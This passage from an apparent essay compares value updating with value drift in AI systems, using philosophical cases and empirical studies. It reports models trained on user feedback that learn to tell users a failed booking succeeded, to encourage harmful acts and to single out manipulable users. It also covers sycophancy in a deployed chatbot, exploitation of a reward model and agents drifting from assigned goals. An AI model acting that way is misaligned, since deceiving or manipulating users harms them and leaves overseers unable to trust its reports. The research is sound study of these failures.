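| Happy Parent | 12 / 8 | 4 / 128 | 12 | 38 |
| Unhappy Parent | 120 / 128 | 8 / 12 | 120 | 99 |

The child-free scores don't change if the person remains child-free, so the weights don't affect them. A nudge is legitimate only if the weighted scores favour it both beforehand and afterwards. This test allows the government to nudge Happy Parent to adopt, but not Unhappy Parent.

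The first verdict is surprising, because Pettigrew introduced Happy Parent as a case in which a nudge towards adoption seemed illegitimate. It also depends very little on the weights, since a future self who scores parenthood at 128 outweighs the present self's objection with only a little over 1/30 of the total weight. If the cult could make Elsa love jazz as intensely, its influence could pass the same test. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but this exception would hardly cover a love of jazz. Elsa's best protection is that the scores apply to whole histories, so she can score a history lower because of how she came to love jazz.

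*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies Pettigrew's method to artificial agents. The method would correct one fault of the indifferent gardening robot, which was willing to burn its flower seed to gain 0.1 units of grass score, although it would lose 25 units of flower score after the switch. With weights of 3/4 on grass and 1/4 on flowers, burning the seed gains 0.075 and loses 6.25, so the robot keeps it. But the method would also give the robot a reason to trigger a switch to any function with high enough expected scores. Armstrong's correction terms prevent this.

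Even asking whether the later self would approve requires a theory of good reasoning. Thaler and Sunstein judge a nudge by what people would say if they had full information and none of their irrational habits, but Pettigrew points out that experts disagree about which habits are irrational. Suppose a nudge would make someone raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether they would approve may depend on whether their idealised self still discounts the future heavily. Many people have never settled how much their future selves should count, so there may be no existing weight for the government to respect.

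### How the change came about

In the account that introduced Daniel, Elsa and Finley, the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person determined it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have joined the cult freely, but its methods then took away her ability to leave. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but commercial incentives shaped the recommendations, and recommendation systems can encourage compulsive use.

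One reader objected to this account by comparing some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where people can't safely stop halfway. Someone might want to make a change that they couldn't interrupt, and a better-informed version of them might agree. The reader concluded that a change could be acceptable without being legitimate in this sense. The reply was that the example has some force, but that it is doubtful that each person has a single better-informed self, or that anyone could know now what that self would accept.

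The reply also admitted that the standard would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless each person could somehow back out. The reply defended the standard on the grounds that giving up on legitimate processes risks much worse results. That is plausible when the person at the button may be wrong or self-interested, but it is a reason for caution and doesn't show that the change itself would be bad.

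Another difficulty is that people don't start from values they chose. A different reader argued that powerful people have shaped many existing values for their own ends, for example by stirring up nationalism. If so, someone could freely develop their values from initial ones that others imposed. Children raise the same problem, since they can't direct their own upbringing, yet few people think all upbringing is illegitimate. The account's author called it a starting point and planned to test it on parenting and education.

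Judging a change of values by the process that produced it avoids the need for a correct utility function, but designers still have to choose a process. Spizzirri makes this objection to constructivism, the view that moral truths are the results of a rational procedure. Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas describe different procedures, and data on how people behave can't show which is right.

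### Who may authorise a change

Authorisation matters more for machines than for people. Nobody is entitled to overwrite Elsa's taste in music, but an engineer may be entitled to correct a delivery drone, such as the one that refused a more accurate figure for the phone's reliability. That correction fails the earlier-self standard because the drone refused it, and it fails the evidence standard if the drone's linking rule doesn't allow for it. The drone would approve afterwards, but it would have no control over the process. Most people would still want the engineer to make the correction.

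Leaving such decisions to the drone would be risky. *Proper value learning through indifference* warns that nobody knows how an artificial agent with a strong desire to improve its values would try to improve them. It recommends pairing indifference with a separate module that regulates any desire for improvement.

But permission can itself result from influence. Spizzirri describes an assistant that always asks for explicit approval and gradually builds emotional rapport with its users, because trusting users are easier to assist. The users come to approve actions they would once have refused. An assistant could have permission for every change it made to someone's values and still fail the process standard.

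### What a value learner can represent

Evidence is the easiest standard to build in, because a fixed prior and linking rule already determine which changes the evidence supports. If a value learner can predict the overall function it would have after a change, it can also compare futures by that function and by its present one, which gives it a version of the earlier and later selves' judgements. To combine these judgements as Pettigrew does, the designers must supply the weights and a common scale.

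Judging the process by which values change is harder, but not impossible. Candidate utility functions score complete histories, so a candidate can give a low score to a history in which a cult drugged Elsa and a high score to one in which Daniel taught himself. The designers would have to define coercion well enough for the agent to recognise it, and a capable agent might find methods of coercion that their definition doesn't cover. The agent can check little about authorisation beyond whether a signal came through the right channel.

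Callard's aspirant fits the value-learning model least well, because a value learner can pursue a value only if one of its candidate utility functions already scores histories by that value. Daniel could begin to pursue the value of jazz before he could say what it was, and he expected his later self to correct his idea of it.

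## Updating and drift in trained AI systems

Most trained AI systems have no separate candidate utility functions, prior or linking rule that an engineer could compare with an original record. A language model, for example, is a set of numerical weights, and developers don't write a prior over utility functions into them. Some designs are closer to the theory than others, and the table compares an assistant with an explicit belief about its user's goal, a language model trained against a frozen reward model, and a language model that developers keep retraining on its users' feedback.

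| | Explicit belief over goals | Frozen reward model | Continual user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | The range of goals used in training | The reward model's starting weights | The language model's current weights |
| Linking rule | A model of how people act, given a goal | The formula that turns people's comparisons into scores | The training method that turns ratings into new weights |
| Evidence | What the person does | Comparisons that people made beforehand | Users' ratings of the system's own responses |
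| Can the system's actions reach the feedback? | They can affect what the person does, but not the goal | Not until developers retrain the reward model | Yes |

The first column is close to a literal description. The other two are analogies, and the last is a loose one.

### An assistant that infers a building plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to play an assistance game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan for it. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one placed or removed by mistake.

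The prior comes from a collection of house plans, and the linking rule comes from a simulated person. A simulation that only maximised its score finished 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. The best simulation combined imitation of five real players with some planning ahead, and it finished 26%.

The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves. If it builds a wall too high and the person breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. This is a value update, or at least a trained network's approximation of one.

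The best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built only 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues then used their best simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
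|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will do, as code autocomplete does | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The study has no full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because people find it hard to judge a move in isolation.

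The game selects the plan before anyone moves, so the assistant's goal is uninfluenceable. But during training, the network's predictions tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the network's effective prior would have shifted towards whichever houses came last, which is a form of value drift.

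*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to language-model assistants. It describes each possible goal in ordinary language and prompts a language model to act as a user who has that goal. The linking rule therefore depends on how well the model imitates people, which is harder to check than a written formula.

### Training against a frozen reward model

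In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. A common formula sets the probability that someone prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, so a one-point lead implies a 73% chance. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, the reward model's parameters stay frozen during this stage, and a penalty keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself.

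A frozen reward model gives each response a single score, so the language model has no candidate goals to choose between. It learns to score well, which is neither a value update nor a change in the training objective. It can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's language models for social chat. The reward model scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta tested this version on real users, engagement fell by 2.9% among those who used it.

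The freeze lasts only one cycle. After each release, Meta collected new conversations and trained new reward models on them. Version 12 used too many emoji, so the developers changed the guidelines for the people who judged responses. This changed the linking rule, so it counts as value drift, although it corrected a fault. It also shows how a system's behaviour can affect the standard by which developers judge its successors, even if the system can't change the reward model during training.

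### Learning to manipulate users

Feedback from users is much easier for a system to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models that rated each conversation. Each round of training used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and the next round used new conversations.

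The model had already been through safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book something, and the booking system always returned an error that the users couldn't see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist and encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they wanted approval for it.

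Few real users might reward advice like that. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary users with "gameable" ones, whom the model could influence, by harmful means, to give good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users, both groups opened their conversations identically, so the model had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

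The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced one kind of manipulation with another. The model stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of booking. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that subtitles can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the filter removes one behaviour but leaves the incentive that produced it.

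Ordinary tests can miss harmful behavior. The conference version of the paper by Williams and colleagues reports scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, where a higher score is worse. The original model scored 0.14, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13. A therapy model trained with added safety examples scored 0.06 but still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting.

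The experiments show that the incentive can produce such manipulation without anyone intending to train a manipulative system. These users were simulated and the booking system never worked, so we can't infer how often it would happen in practice. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### User feedback outside the laboratory

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.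 The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI promised in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users later regret. But a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to change what people want, as Carroll and colleagues proved for real-time reward.

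At Meta, Nie and colleagues were more cautious about user signals. They trained models to predict several signals, but found the data noisy and used only two to select training examples, whether a user would reply within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Their main reward came from trained annotators, though the whole process was still meant to increase engagement.

Later research has examined the effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often models used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They complement the work with simulated users, but they didn't test whether training on feedback creates the manipulation.

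More careful users might not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update perfectly by Bayes' rule and know that a chatbot may be sycophantic. These users can still become confident in something false, although they quickly detect a very sycophantic chatbot. A user misled in this way could give an honest thumbs-up that leads developers to the wrong conclusion.

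### Do language models revise beliefs coherently?

A change in a system's values can count as an update only if the system revises its beliefs coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely the changes in a language model's probabilities after it reads evidence match those that Bayes' rule would produce from the model's own estimates. Across five families of pretrained models with no further training, the larger and more capable models were more consistent. But coherence may not last through a long task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies a similar measure to games with hidden information and finds that consistency declines as the game goes on.

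*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the idea behind the expectation test to measure whether a model's starting probabilities predict how they will change. Suppose that claims a model first rates at 80% rise to 86% on average after it reasons about them, while claims it rates at 20% fall to 14%. The overall average stays at 50%, but the model becomes more confident in what it already believed. The slope of the change against the starting probability is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, whereas for a coherent reasoner it would be zero.

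*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a related test to a model's own generated text. This text gives the model no new information about the outside world, so the model's probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction as it reads the text. The paper cites earlier experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models failed this kind of test on simple statistical problems.

These studies mostly measure updating about facts, which is only one ingredient of value updating. They don't measure value drift, because a model could pass all of them and still have a bad goal, or fail them while its goal stayed the same.

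### Do agents keep an assigned goal?

In research on language-model agents, "goal drift" means that an agent departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 rounds of trading, each model also read news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

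The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal drops under this pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When agents were given a simple statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Also telling them that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other almost eliminated the drift.

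Agents had more difficulty when they had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable drift in its purchases across 240 runs, some with 64 rounds on the temporary goal, but it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it had bought earlier.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, all of which resisted the original pressure almost perfectly. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the earlier agent had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within the time allowed.

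Some of this behaviour could be value updating. An email from an unhappy investor is evidence about what the fund's owners want, and an agent with vague instructions might reasonably give it some weight. Stricter instructions reduced the drift, which suggests that ambiguity explains part of it. Other cases look like errors in execution. Several models in the study by Menon and colleagues put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

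Whether an agent has drifted can also depend on which goal counts as the original. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions from pursuing profit to cutting emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. Continuing to pursue profit is goal drift relative to the new instructions, but an agent designed to preserve its first goal would do the same.

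A model's trained values can also conflict with its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives coding agents constraints that favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agents broke constraints that opposed security or privacy much more often than those that protected either. The agents' weights didn't change during the task, so they may have been reverting to values they already had. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift is an open problem.

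### How values move during training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers put it through post-training to make it a useful assistant. Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, track the values a model expresses at each stage. In one experiment, they changed only the algorithm that learned from the preference data, and the resulting models expressed different values. The data alone therefore didn't determine what the models learned, much as two value learners with different linking rules can draw different conclusions from the same remark.

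*The Value Axis* (2026) looks for a pattern of activity inside a model that indicates whether the model is on the right track. The experiment trained 50 models, each to prefer a different word. After training, this internal measure ranked the preferred word highest more often in 44 of the models, and the average rise across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. But artificially increasing the same activity where the word appeared in a user's prompt did not make models choose the word more often, so the activity may not be what drives the choice.

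Both studies measure changes in values, but without a readable prior or linking rule they can't show whether these are updates or drift.

### Separating the explanations

Training changed the booking assistant's weights and behaviour in a way that fits several descriptions. The assistant may have learned that users want reassurance, which would resemble a value update. Training may instead have replaced a concern for users with a desire for high ratings, which would be value drift. Or the model may have no general goal and have only acquired a habit of announcing success.

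Looking only at periods when the weights are fixed also doesn't help distinguish value updating from drift. A model's response to a long conversation follows from those weights, so someone could always invent a prior and linking rule under which the response counts as updating. Researchers therefore have to specify both in advance, and can then vary one thing at a time.

| Keep the same | Vary | What value updating predicts |
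|---|---|---|
| Weights, instructions and length of the task | Whether messages say anything about what the employer wants | Only informative messages change the agent's choices |
| Earlier trades | Whether the employer approved them | The agent gives more weight to approved trades |
| Training examples and method | The order of the examples | The same final values, if people's wishes were stable |
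| What users want | Whether they can check the result | The agent treats both groups alike |

Arike and colleagues ran a version of the first test in which they replaced an agent's earlier responses with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of replaced responses, which suggests that agents copy patterns in what they have read. Value updating can't explain the rise, because random text contains no information about the employer's wishes. But an agent that copies nonsense can't use the trading tools, and the score counts that failure as drift. So the result may show the agent failing to carry out its task rather than adopting a new goal. Most of the correlations behind this result were also not statistically significant.

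The booking experiment gives stronger evidence on the last test, even though it didn't vary what users could see. A false report of a reservation doesn't give users the table they asked for, so the model can't have learned to make one from better information about what users want. It learned what earns a good rating from people who can't see the error. A further experiment could show half the users the error message during training and then test the model with both groups. If the model were honest only with those who could see the error, this would favour the rating explanation over a general habit of announcing success.

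The source of a change is easier to find when a system has separate parts. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight simulated people and tested it with the others, so they could change the linking rule while keeping the same collection of house plans. Bhatia and colleagues could change the training algorithm while keeping the same data, but the algorithm affects the whole language model. Their experiment can show that the learning method matters, but not which part of the resulting model corresponds to a prior or a linking rule.
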